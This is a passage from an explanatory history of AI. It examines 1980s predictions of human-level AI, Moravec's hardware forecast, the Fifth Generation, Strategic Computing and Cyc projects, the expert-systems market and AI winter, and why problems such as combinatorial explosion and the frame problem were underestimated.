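Schank himself supplied the best evidence on the other side. He told the panel that ten years earlier Eugene Charniak, another AI researcher, had warned him that he was promising too much and that the things he wanted to do were very hard. Schank had answered, "I think I can do them in ten years." He told the audience that the ten years were now up, that he hadn't done them, and that he might not manage them in fifty.

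Schank told this story from memory and to make a point, but people seldom invent stories in which they were wrong and a colleague was right. It is less clear what the story shows about human-level AI, because he didn't list the things he had wanted to do, and his research was about getting computers to understand language, which many people would consider a large part of human intelligence but not all of it. The story is also about what he believed in 1974, so it makes him an example of a researcher who had learned his lesson before the boom peaked.

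Danny Hillis, who later designed parallel computers, visited MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974 and found the field growing explosively, according to a recollection that Muehlhauser takes from Pamela McCorduck's history. He thought general-purpose intelligence might not be far off. When he joined the laboratory as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and methods that worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems. His optimism also dates from the mid-1970s, and he did not say how many years he thought it would take.

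B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University recalled optimism from closer to the boom. He told the 1984 panel that "even five years ago", or about 1979, AI people had gone around talking about how they were going to clone the human mind, and that this had frightened him. He didn't name them or mention a deadline.

Chandrasekaran also described a belief he thought was still common in 1984, that the existing systems worked and "all it takes is more of the same". If a program with a few hundred rules could advise doctors, perhaps one with 30,000 rules, running on a faster machine, could do nearly anything. Someone who accepted this would naturally have expected human-level AI soon, since it would take only as long as writing the rules. Chandrasekaran was criticizing the idea and may have made it cruder than its holders would have. But he had no obvious reason to attack a belief that nobody held,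 so some researchers or programmers probably did think human-level AI was mainly a matter of scale and might arrive soon.

Johnson wrote that the press's futuristic stories were sometimes exaggerated but "often accurate accounts of the scientists' own predictions", or of claims by their companies' publicity departments. He didn't say which of these predictions had dates. One scientist he quoted at length, Edward Fredkin of MIT, thought it inevitable that machines would surpass people, and said that AI would make more progress in fifty thousand seconds, about 14 hours, than humans had made in fifty thousand years. Fredkin, who was then programming a simulation of a mouse in a maze, was describing how fast machines would advance once they could design their successors, and he gave Johnson no date for when that would happen.

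The general public may have been more optimistic than the researchers, in a vague way. M. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science* on the same panel, had just attended a seminar on AI for people from many backgrounds. Most of them made no distinction between AI and computers in general, and they were sure that researchers could do anything. But when he discussed particular uses, such as teaching machines, their expectations were so low that he had to raise them. Schank recalled that when he first explained his work to people, twenty years earlier, they would ask, "You mean computers can't do that already?" An audience like this could easily have taken a ten-year plan for better computers as a prediction that machines would think by the end of it.

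### Moravec's forty years

Moravec gave the fullest argument for a date. He published it in 1988 in his book *Mind Children*, and it takes four steps.

1. *Measure a small piece of the brain.* Moravec chose the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because its function is comparatively simple: it detects edges and movement. He later spelled out the arithmetic in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. The retina processes about ten images a second, each of a million points. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Multiplying the three figures gives a billion instructions a second, which, according to *The Universal Robot*, a later paper of his, was the power of a Cray 2, one of the leading supercomputers of the 1980s.
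2. *Scale up to the whole brain.* He extrapolated by the number of neurons and got ten trillion operations a second, as much as ten thousand Crays.
3. *Find the trend in the price of computing.* He worked out how much calculation a dollar had bought over the previous hundred years, from clerks with pen and paper through mechanical calculators and vacuum tubes to silicon chips. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, the points rose steeply.
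4. *Extend the line until it reaches ten trillion.* In the book, a $10 million supercomputer gets there before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

The two dates in the last step imply that the price of the same computing power falls by a factor of ten thousand in about twenty years, or halves roughly every year and a half. A rough check starting from the mid-1980s gives a similar answer. A workstation that carried out a million instructions a second then cost tens of thousands of dollars, say $30,000. Offering ten trillion instructions a second for $1,000 requires 300 million times as much computing power per dollar. That takes about 28 doublings, or 42 years at the same rate, which leads to about 2027.

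(Moravec later remembered the details a little differently. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, an account from 2004, the computer costs $10,000 and arrives "by about 2020 or 2030".)

Errors in the second step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, matter surprisingly little, though it looks like the weakest step because the brain is not simply a larger retina. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* reports that the retina has about 100 million neurons, and the modern estimate for the whole brain is 86 billion. Using that ratio of 860 instead of Moravec's 10,000 would reduce the target to a little under a trillion operations a second. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) later compared the two by size and put the brain at 100,000 times larger than the retina, which raises the target to a hundred trillion. If computing power doubles every year and a half, the smaller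 target brings the date forward by about five years and the larger one delays it by about five. Even a thousandfold underestimate of the brain would delay the date by only 15 years.

The calculation's much greater weakness is that it gives a date only for affordable hardware. It becomes a forecast of human-level AI only if suitable programs appear at about the same time. Moravec believed they would, and he expected machines to surpass people in every important way within about fifty years, or by the late 2030s. He thought most of intelligence lies in the unconscious work of perceiving and moving, which he had watched early robots do very slowly because they lacked computing power.

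McCarthy, who had supervised Moravec's doctorate, disagreed. He thought a 1960s computer, running about a million instructions a second, would be enough for human-level AI once somebody had the right theory. Moravec's requirement was ten million times higher. If McCarthy was right, hardware trends couldn't be used to predict the date, because the field was waiting for an idea. Neither view gave a reason to expect human-level AI within ten years, since McCarthy's offered no way to predict when the idea would come and Moravec's implied that computers would be far too weak for decades.

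Moravec's contemporaries did not treat him as a pessimist either. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of an interview he gave that year, almost nobody took his book's prediction seriously. If most researchers had expected human-level AI within ten years, they should have found his forecast of forty too slow. Some may have been reacting to his other claims, particularly that machines would inherit the Earth from people, and the mood in the industry had soured by 1988. Even so, their reaction is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that human-level AI was close.

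Moravec later gave similar dates. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, included in Elon University's archive of predictions, he said that robots could be as smart as people by 2040.

In April 2026, Hans Moravec, aged 77 and retired, let a journalist visit him after many years of avoiding publicity. According to Huxiu, he said that AI was broadly on track with his forecast and that the rest would not take long. Asked about his foresight, he said that sometimes one just gets lucky. He also admitted a large mistake. He had assumed that people would build advanced AI from modules, each designed and programmed for particular abilities, and he had not taken neural networks seriously, even though Geoffrey Hinton was developing them down the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon. He was astonished that they could pass for human in conversation.

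Forecasters tend to grade themselves generously, but others have also praised the hardware half of the prediction. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list of interview questions drafted with AI models, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2026) calls the forecast of ten trillion operations a second for about $1,000 "remarkably accurate". The date for human-level AI has not arrived, since forty years from the book's publication is 2028 and fifty is 2038.

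### How much of the claim survives

Muehlhauser knew of no survey that asked experts about human-level AI between Michie's in 1972 and one in 2005, so surveys can't show what researchers expected during the expert systems boom. The median answer in 1972 was between 20 and 50 years. That estimate could have become shorter in the excitement of 1983 or longer after the disappointments of the 1970s. The interviews suggest that it grew longer, at least among the field's leaders.

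Leaders such as McCarthy and Minsky were not typical. They had been in the field since the 1950s and had seen its early forecasts fail. Muehlhauser quotes Crevier's remark that when funding returned, some older researchers cautioned their younger colleagues against claiming too much, which implies that some of the younger ones needed the caution. Companies were also filling their AI groups with people who, Schank complained, had read one book on the subject. Hardly anyone recorded when these newcomers expected human-level AI to arrive.

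Researchers may have hoped for more than they said in public. Those who feared another collapse in funding had a reason to sound patient. We know of Schank's ten-year hope only because he told the story after the ten years had passed, and others may have kept similar hopes to themselves. But some researchers also had a reason to sound bold. Feigenbaum and Hayes-Roth were trying to attract customers and investors, and a promise of human-level AI within ten years would have been excellent advertising. Yet in their conversations with Johnson, they talked about sales, better access to expertise, and a timescale of a hundred years.

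The common claim that researchers in the 1980s expected human-level AI within a decade is therefore wrong about what leading researchers said. It may be right about some newcomers and enthusiasts, and it is closer to the truth for the 1970s, when Schank gave himself ten years and Hillis thought general intelligence might be near. It also holds for what many people expected of the industry, if "AI" means expert systems like R1. In 1984 an optimist could reasonably have predicted that expert systems would be common in large companies by 1994 and still agreed with Minsky that a machine with human abilities might take until 2084.

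## What did the ten-year AI programmes of the 1980s promise and deliver?

Several large research programmes of the 1980s had written ten-year plans, so their results are easier to check than the predictions researchers made to reporters. Japan's Fifth Generation project came first, in 1982. The US Defense Department and a consortium of American companies followed within about two years. Their planners sometimes mentioned human intelligence, but their numerical targets were for processor speeds, vocabulary sizes and numbers of rules. The programmes reached many of their hardware targets. They mostly failed at tasks that required a machine to make sense of a text or a scene, and none came near human-level AI.

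### What Japan's planners wanted by the 1990s

A committee under Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo worked on the Fifth Generation plan for two years and presented it at an international conference in October 1981. The planners began with Japan's social problems. According to a summary from the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC, 1982), they wanted the computers of the 1990s to raise productivity in farming and public services, save energy and help the country cope with an ageing population. The machines had to be usable by people without technical training, so they would accept speech, pictures and documents, converse in everyday language, and learn and draw inferences as people do. The committee thought it natural to hope for such systems in about ten years.

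One sentence comes close to a ten-year forecast of human-level AI. In JIPDEC's summary, the intelligence of fifth-generation systems would improve "to approach that of a human being". Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, quotes another English version that says "to match that of a human being". The difference is large, since almost any progress counts as approaching. Neither version specified a test for this. Still, to anyone who read "match" in 1982, a plan backed by a major government seemed to promise human-level AI for the 1990s. This may be one source of the belief that AI researchers expected human-level AI within ten years.

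The numerical targets were much narrower. Gaines, a computer scientist writing in 1984, compared them with what already existed.

| Area | Japanese target | What existed by 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 100,000 words, 90% accuracy, at most 30% of the cost of human translation | A Spanish–English system in practical use |
| Answering questions | 5,000 words and 10,000 rules | R1, with about 2,500 rules |
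| Speech | A voice-operated typewriter with 10,000 words | Systems with 1,000 words and under 10% error |
| Inference | 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second | 30,000 a second on the project's first machine |

Gaines called the targets for speech and question answering "not very demanding", and thought much the same about translation, at least of technical texts. But he also quoted Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early leader in machine translation who had lost faith in it by 1962. Bar-Hillel considered full automation "wholly utopian", because authors write for readers who have background knowledge and can reason plausibly from it. The Japanese planners partly allowed for this objection by leaving a tenth of the work to human translators. However, a program that is right 90% of the time can't necessarily identify which 10% is wrong, so a person has to find the errors.

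### Logic programming and parallel machines

The planners based the project on logic programming, starting from a language called Prolog. A Prolog program consists of facts and rules, and the computer works out how to use them. For example, a program might contain the facts that Akiko is a parent of Ken and Ken is a parent of Yumi, and the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks for a grandparent of Yumi, the computer applies the rule to the two facts and returns Akiko.

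1. The computer matches the question with the rule's conclusion. Z is Yumi, and it now has to find X and Y.
2. It looks for a parent of Yumi and finds Ken, so Y is Ken.
3. It looks for a parent of Ken and finds Akiko, so X is Akiko.

Each match counts as roughly one logical inference, and the project measured its machines' speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. In a large program, hundreds of facts and rules may match at each step. A parallel machine has many processors, so it can follow up several matches at the same time. The planners relied on this for most of the extra speed.

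Gaines pointed out two weaknesses in Prolog. It follows one line of reasoning to its end before it tries the next, so the order of the rules can determine whether it finds an answer. It also treats anything it can't prove as false. If nobody has entered Yumi's other grandparents, the program concludes that she has no others.

John McCarthy visited the project's research institute, asked who was working on common-sense knowledge, and learned that nobody was. In 1983 he correctly expected the parallel logic machines to succeed, because building them was straightforward engineering. He also rightly doubted that ten years would be enough for the more ambitious goals, some of which required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule.

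### The verdicts of 1992

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project cost ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers. ICOT, the institute that ran it, finished with several parallel machines that had about 1,000 processors in total. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* also lists an operating system, a program for proving theorems and a system for legal reasoning. ICOT's engineers based all this software on KL1, a logic programming language they had developed.

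The machines reached about 100 million LIPS, more than 3,000 times the speed of the project's first machine but only the bottom of the target range. The *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, one of several assessments written at the end of the project, says ICOT more than reached its original goal, but adds that the LIPS it achieved "may not quite be the original LIPS", presumably because one step in KL1 was not the same amount of work as one step in Prolog.

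ICOT's list of achievements includes neither the translator nor the voice-operated typewriter. Natural language processing appears only as one of the fields where researchers would later apply the technology.

Wolfgang Bibel of the Technical University Darmstadt defended the project most warmly. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) wrote that it had achieved all its core milestones, had dropped some less central topics for good reasons, and was "an outstanding success". He blamed the bad press partly on the original report, which he said had included, for political reasons, a vision of knowledge engineering that the public mistook for the final targets. This defence holds for the machines but is weaker for the rest, because the planners had attached vocabularies, accuracy rates and costs to the vision, and people generally take such numbers for targets. Bibel acknowledged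 that he had shared the outlook of the project's leader, Kazuhiro Fuchi, since 1979 and that readers might think him biased. He also conceded that an economist would have to call the project a total failure, since its economic impact was probably close to zero.

Other sympathetic researchers claimed less. Shapiro (1992) agreed that ICOT had reached its technological goals. He had hoped it would also prove logic programming better than the alternatives, but it had shown only that logic programming was practical. He wryly described members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" standing up one after another at the evaluation workshop to praise the project and urge two government officials to keep the institute open. Clark (1992), in another *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, believed ICOT's claims but considered them "as yet unproven in the eyes of the world outside Japan". Tick (1992),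 who had spent a year at ICOT, wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that its less visible success was a generation of computer scientists who had learned to work with people from other companies, universities and countries.

Most of these evaluators had worked with ICOT or wanted it to survive. Their praise for the engineering is therefore weaker evidence than their admissions that hardly anyone was using the results.

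The press was harsher. Watkins, in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reproduces a New York Times report of June 5, 1992, which describes the project as "fizzling to a close" and says its software was free to anyone who wanted it, even foreigners. The newspaper attributed this outcome to the computer industry moving in another direction. While ICOT designed special processors for logic, manufacturers of ordinary microprocessors made theirs faster every year. Fuchi remarked that critics had called the project reckless ten years earlier and now complained that it had failed to achieve "such grand goals".

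### MCC, Alvey and other responses to Japan

Edward Feigenbaum did much to alarm the West about the Japanese plan. He gave an invited lecture at the 1981 conference and praised the project's prospects. Then, according to Garvey, he toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. Thirteen American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Britain launched the $500 million Alvey programme, and Europe launched a larger one called ESPRIT.

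When the Fifth Generation project ended, Americans in computing described it as a failure, and many claimed they had never taken the threat seriously. Garvey complains that nobody judged the Western programmes as strictly. He quotes a participant at a conference on the American military programme who considered the programme "already a success" because "We've got the money."

### Strategic Computing and its three military applications

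DARPA, the Defense Department agency formerly called ARPA, presented the Strategic Computing programme to Congress in October 1983. According to the abstract of the plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), the overall goal was to provide the country with "a broad line of machine intelligence technology" and to demonstrate applications of it. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* reprints a passage in which the planners imagined "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could carry out reconnaissance and attacks. Building such vehicles was an ambitious goal, but a narrow one compared with human-level AI.

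The programme lasted ten years and cost about a billion dollars, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*. DARPA chose applications that would appeal to each of the armed services: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a battle management system for the Navy. All three relied on shared technologies, for which DARPA set milestones. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate and Battle Management* reports that one milestone was to understand speech in real time, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office or 500 in a noisy place.

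The milestones for expert systems were bolder. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second. Its planners believed that slow computers had held expert systems back, and the same programme was going to pay for much faster computers. But people also had to write the rules, and the 475 rules in MYCIN, the medical expert system, had taken twenty person-years. At that rate 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years, so the plan depended on a much quicker way to build expert systems, which nobody had yet found.

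The main history of the programme is *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). DARPA commissioned it but gave the two historians less access to its records than they asked for, and eventually cancelled their contract. *ARPA and SCI*, a review on the essayist Gwern's website, includes long extracts from the book.

Martin Marietta built the eight-ton driverless vehicle and tested it in Colorado. In early 1986 the engineers installed a camera that could turn to follow bends, and the vehicle began to veer back and forth until it ran off the road. They corrected the software, but the 40-pound camera stripped its gears whenever the vehicle stopped suddenly. In autumn the low sun glittering on pebbles in the tarmac confused the vision program, as did tree shadows, repair patches and tracked-in dirt. Time magazine reported that the Pentagon hoped for a model that could travel at 25 miles an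 hour by the 1990s, and that its vision system would need a processor about ten times as powerful as the supercomputers of the time.

Martin Marietta could not risk failing in public demonstrations, so it increasingly built whatever the next milestone required and neglected more general abilities. Another company, ADS, had an obstacle-avoidance program that worked only on roads, and ADS could not even test it in a parking lot. Passing a milestone was therefore poor evidence of progress toward a machine that could see. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987, according to Communications of the ACM, although related work at Carnegie Mellon helped later researchers.

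DARPA had also hired two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to develop a generic expert system that all the applications could use. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who had told a newspaper in 1983 that AI might take a couple of centuries, was running DARPA's computing office by 1987 and was about to end both contracts. The application teams used custom-written software instead, which was less powerful and less versatile than they had planned. In 1993 Frederick Hayes-Roth, Teknowledge's former chief scientist, wrote that the current generation of expert systems had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

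Other parts of the programme did well. Speech recognition advanced, and DARPA's money helped show that computers with thousands of processors could work and be sold. A planning program called DART organized logistics for the first Gulf War. Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, claimed that it repaid thirty years of the agency's AI spending within months. *ARPA and SCI* points out that such a saving could equally show how inefficient military logistics had been, or how little DARPA had spent on AI.

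Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing produced real technical successes but never achieved machine intelligence. They think it "failed for want of connection", because its managers advanced some components but could not join them into a system. The review on Gwern's website blames the AI methods more directly, arguing that the fast computers arrived but expert systems could not use them. The review's explanation seems better, because no amount of coordination would have helped while one of the components didn't work. Roland and Shiman themselves wrote that "AI did not scale", meaning that programs which handled small problems broke down on larger ones.

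The plan is also doubtful evidence of what anyone at DARPA believed. Roland and Shiman asked their interviewees to name one programme document that could be taken at face value, and none could. The historians concluded that the elaborate plan had served to sell the programme and bore little resemblance to the daily work. Its targets are therefore better evidence of what DARPA thought Congress would pay for than of what its researchers expected.

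### Cyc and the knowledge principle

Of these projects, Cyc's goal was the closest to human-level AI. Douglas Lenat started it at MCC around 1984. He and Feigenbaum argued for what they called the knowledge principle, which held that a program performs well mainly because of its specific knowledge, and much less because of its general reasoning methods. Expert systems seemed to confirm this within narrow fields. If the principle held for intelligence in general, a program with broad abilities would need an enormous amount of broad knowledge, including common-sense knowledge.

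Lenat planned for only part of it to be entered by hand. His plan depended on the idea that knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire. Communications of the ACM illustrates this with two sentences, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". A reader can parse them correctly only by knowing that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. A program without such facts can't learn much from a book, because it can't interpret the sentences. So people would first have to supply the facts. As the collection grew, the program would be able to interpret more text, until it had enough facts to learn the rest from books and newspapers. Lenat expected it to reach that point in the mid-1990s.

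Douglas Lenat estimated that people would need about 2,000 person-years to encode an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge, according to Communications of the ACM. That was a large but feasible task for 200 people over ten years. One history credits him with 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, but these figures probably describe the whole consortium, and his Cyc project's share must have been much smaller.

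In 1994, as MCC was breaking up, Cyc moved to a private company, which has kept adding to it and selling licences. It now has 30 million rules, a thousand times as many as DARPA wanted for its expert systems. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually learn on its own, but it never did. Communications of the ACM attributes this partly to the impossibility of building one consistent body of knowledge. For example, Dracula is a vampire, but there are no vampires. After four decades and 30 million rules, it is hard to believe that staffing was the only problem, though supporters could argue that Cyc never had the staff Lenat had asked for, which might explain a delay of some years.

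The voice-operated typewriter that Japan's planners wanted came from a statistical approach. A group at IBM gave up on encoding knowledge about language and trained a model to guess each word from the words before it. The group's best source of text was 100 million words of legal documents, which IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the group's system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech. Communications of the ACM notes that IBM did not regard the work as AI. The work played no part in the ten-year plans.

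### XCON and the market for expert systems

Expert systems for business came much closer to fulfilling their promise, because the promise was smaller. DEC said that XCON, which configured its computers, and a related system together saved more than $40 million a year. Nearly every textbook and magazine article on expert systems reported that XCON had cut months from delivery times. The savings figure comes from DEC, which was proud of the program, but the company also kept expanding it.

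The expansion was expensive. According to Communications of the ACM, DEC had 59 technical employees maintaining its internal expert systems by 1989. Even if each cost the company $150,000 a year, a high estimate, the total was about $9 million, well below the reported savings. DEC could afford this because it configured so many computers. Most customers had no task large enough to justify such a staff. They had bought expert systems to rely less on scarce specialists, but then had to hire AI specialists, who were even scarcer and whose wages the boom had driven up.

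Peter Hart, who co-founded an AI company in 1983, remembered that during the boom a new one seemed to form every week. Feigenbaum co-founded three. Two companies that grew out of MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. Like ICOT's logic machines, these Lisp machines had to compete with general-purpose computers, which cost less and were improving quickly. Once general-purpose computers could run Lisp well enough, few customers had a reason to pay for special hardware. The market for Lisp machines collapsed around 1987, and sales of expert system software slumped soon afterward.

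The history of relational databases, which store information in linked tables, suggests that hype alone did not cause the collapse. Relational databases also began as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed, and startups with close ties to universities sold them at about the same time, but companies such as Oracle grew rich on them. According to Communications of the ACM, the difference was that most customers for expert systems struggled to develop the skills to use them effectively.

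### How severe was the AI winter?

Historians agree that an AI winter followed but disagree about how long and how deep it was. Communications of the ACM calls it "a two-decade slump". Senator dates its end to the mid-1990s. Garvey dates the lowest point to 1996, when Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue, and the start of the recovery to their rematch a year later.

The case for a long AI winter rests largely on published mentions of AI and awards to its researchers. In Google's collection of English-language books, mentions of artificial intelligence fell to less than a third of their peak by 2010 and were still falling. No AI researcher won the Turing Award between 1995 and 2010. But counts of a phrase measure how popular the phrase is, and companies had a reason to avoid the term "artificial intelligence". Some continued the same kind of work under other names, and in the 1990s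 programs that applied hand-written rules came to be called "business logic".

Universities changed much less than the industry. The history in Communications of the ACM found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left the field in large numbers, though grants became harder to get and younger researchers had fewer openings.

People also disagreed about the value of what the boom had produced. *ARPA and SCI* includes several assessments that Roland and Shiman collected. In 1994 the US Commerce Department estimated the world market for AI systems at $900 million, and Michael Schrage of MIT's business school called AI "dollar for dollar" probably the best investment in software development that smart companies had made. Daniel Crevier, a historian who had been excited by expert systems in the early 1980s, thought that to real experts they "amounted to little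 more than sophisticated reminding lists". Both views can be right, because a reminder list can save a company a lot of money if it prevents a repeated mistake, such as forgetting a cable.

Most of the evidence for the AI winter also comes from the United States and Britain. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

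## Why did the unsolved problems look smaller than they were?

Researchers in symbolic AI knew about most of the problems they later failed to solve, but they underestimated them, mainly because their early successes came from tasks that left out the hard parts. A chess program starts with an exact description of the board, a program that stacks blocks has only a few blocks to consider, and a medical expert system relies on a doctor to enter the patient's details. The need for money and attention led people to exaggerate further, but researchers would probably have underestimated the problems anyway.

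### Chess, logic and Moravec's paradox

The early programs did well at things that educated people find difficult. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) reports that in 1957 a program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Such results made it seem reasonable to expect that a machine would soon recognize a cup or follow a nursery story, as any small child can, but that follows only if chess and logic are a fair sample of everything intelligence does.

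Chess, geometry and calculus are a poor sample of problems because they come already translated into symbols. A chess position has 64 squares and at most 32 pieces, and the rules determine every legal move. A good camera picture is about a million numbers, one for the brightness or color of each point, and nothing in them marks where a teacup ends and the table begins. *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) describes what happened when laboratories connected computers to cameras and mechanical arms around 1965. Researchers used bright cubical blocks on a dark table instead of objects like teacups. Even then, computers more powerful than the ones that had handled chess, geometry and calculus could only sometimes, with luck, find and grab a block.

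Robots that moved around were slower still. Shakey, the robot in the *Life* article, took about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene. The Stanford Cart, which Moravec worked on, took five hours to cross a cluttered room because it needed about 15 minutes of computing before each metre. Researchers had badly underestimated how much computing such tasks needed. Muehlhauser quotes Minsky as saying in 1961 that an IBM 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas", though he doubted it. A Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than an IBM 704.

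In his 1988 book, Moravec generalized this experience into what is now called Moravec's paradox. He wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have had up to a billion years to develop sight and movement, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People see and walk so well that they don't notice the work involved, but they do notice the effort of algebra. A researcher who ranks problems by how hard they feel will therefore rank many of them wrongly.

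In January 2026, AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* pointed out that nobody had ever tested the paradox. A test would need a broad sample of tasks, scored for how hard they are for people and for machines. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving those out makes human and machine difficulty look inversely related, even if they aren't across all tasks.

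This is a good objection to using the paradox as a law that predicts which abilities will be hard to automate. It weakens the historical point less, because researchers in the 1960s did wrongly generalize from chess and logic to everything else. AI as Normal Technology also argues that reasoning was never easy to automate. The programs Moravec admired reasoned well only in closed settings with fixed rules, and reasoning about the world outside them takes common-sense knowledge. Allen Newell had similarly called it a myth in 1983 that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate and recognition very hard.

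### Small demonstrations and combinatorial explosion

A program that solves a small problem may be useless on a slightly larger one. The usual cause is the rapid growth of the search tree, known as combinatorial explosion. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) gave 7 as a plausible average number of legal moves in a checkers position and 30 in a chess position. The table shows how many move sequences a program would have to examine if it considered every one.

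| Steps ahead | 7 choices (checkers) | 10 choices | 30 choices (chess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16,807 | 100,000 | 24 million |
| 10 | 282 million | 10 billion | 590 trillion |
| 20 | 8 × 10^16 | 10^20 | 3.5 × 10^29 |

If a problem offers ten choices at each step, a computer that examines a million sequences a second can look five steps ahead in a tenth of a second, but ten steps take nearly three hours and twenty take about three million years. A computer a thousand times faster would see only three steps further in the same time, or about two in chess, which has more choices at each step.

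The number of possible arrangements also grows very quickly with the number of objects. Three labelled blocks can be arranged in stacks on a table in 13 ways, and ten blocks in about 59 million. So a demonstration with three blocks is very weak evidence that the method will work in a kitchen.

Researchers understood this arithmetic, but they wrongly expected to find good rules of thumb soon for ignoring most of the possibilities. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would be enough for a computer to discover an important theorem and compose worthwhile music. Two years later their chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves, though Papert objected that they had not finished debugging it.

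Early progress in machine translation also misled researchers. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes, recalled that they had solved many problems so easily in the first years that a working system seemed close. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

In 1987 David Chapman of MIT proved that some of the difficulty was mathematical. His paper, *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, concerned programs that plan for several goals at once, where the steps toward one goal may undo another. Chapman wrote a planner called TWEAK and showed that any plan it produced would be correct, and that it would find a plan if one existed. He also proved three results about how hard such planning is:

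- If every action has fixed effects, a program can check fairly quickly whether a fact must be true at a given point in a partly ordered plan. The time grows only as a power of the number of steps.
- If an action's effects depend on the situation, as when pressing a switch turns a lamp on or off depending on its current state, the check becomes NP-hard. For problems of this kind, every known method takes exponentially longer in the worst case as the problem grows.
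- Planning in general is undecidable. No program can take every planning problem and always determine whether a solution exists, because a planning problem can encode the workings of any computer program, including the question of whether it ever stops.

The first result offered little reassurance, since Chapman acknowledged that actions with fixed effects could barely describe a world of equal-sized blocks. The third holds only if the number of objects or facts is unlimited, and a robot in a real room faces only finitely many. None of the three results shows how hard typical problems are, and people can't solve every planning problem either. But the results made it hard to believe that a general and efficient planner required only better engineering.

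### Brittle programs and missing knowledge

Expert systems seemed to avoid the combinatorial explosion by replacing search with knowledge. But they were brittle, meaning they worked well in the situations their rules covered and failed abruptly outside them. In his magazine column *AI: great expectations* (1988), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks called expert systems "extremely brittle" and said that broadening their descriptions of the world had been "frustratingly difficult".

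Moravec gave the example of a robot told to go down a hall to the third door, enter, and fetch a cup. Its door-recognition program misses the second door because of garish posters and poor light. Everything else works properly, so the robot counts the third door as the second and drives through the fourth, which opens onto a staircase. Moravec's remedy was a separate program that constantly checks for drops in the floor. This would keep the robot from falling down the stairs, but only because somebody had anticipated that hazard.

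Adding more knowledge was harder than it sounded, because experts can't state much of what they know. Simon's group asked chess players to think aloud, hoping to find the rules they used. One player said, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended". He explained in detail how he might take advantage of this, but couldn't explain how he had noticed it. Dreyfus thought the noticing was the more important part of the skill. A knowledge engineer who interviewed this player could have written down his calculation, but not how he chose what to calculate.

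Experts also leave out things that seem too obvious to mention. In the web edition of a 1984 paper, McCarthy (1996) wrote that if a doctor enters that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of cholera long before then. MYCIN's knowledge base did not include how quickly diarrhea can kill, or even that patients have bodies and can die.

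McCarthy pointed out that this might not matter much to users, because a doctor would know to treat the diarrhea. The doctor's common sense therefore hid the gap. In his 1983 draft *What is common sense and what programs need it*, he wrote that after thirty years of research the field still had no good picture of what knowledge and reasoning common sense involved. This helps explain why it was so hard to estimate the work involved in plans to write that knowledge down, such as Cyc.

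### The frame problem

Even if a program had all the relevant facts, it would still have to keep them up to date. In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described one difficulty with this, which is how to state what an action leaves unchanged. They called it the frame problem.

Suppose a robot stores its knowledge as statements in logic and carries a cup from a table to a shelf. One rule implies that the cup is now on the shelf. It doesn't imply that the lamp is still on or that the door is still open, because logic alone doesn't assume that things stay as they were. The programmer has to add a rule that carrying a cup leaves the lamp on, another that it leaves the door open, and so on. With 50 kinds of action and 200 facts that could change, there are 10,000 combinations, and for nearly all of them the rule would be that the action doesn't change the fact.

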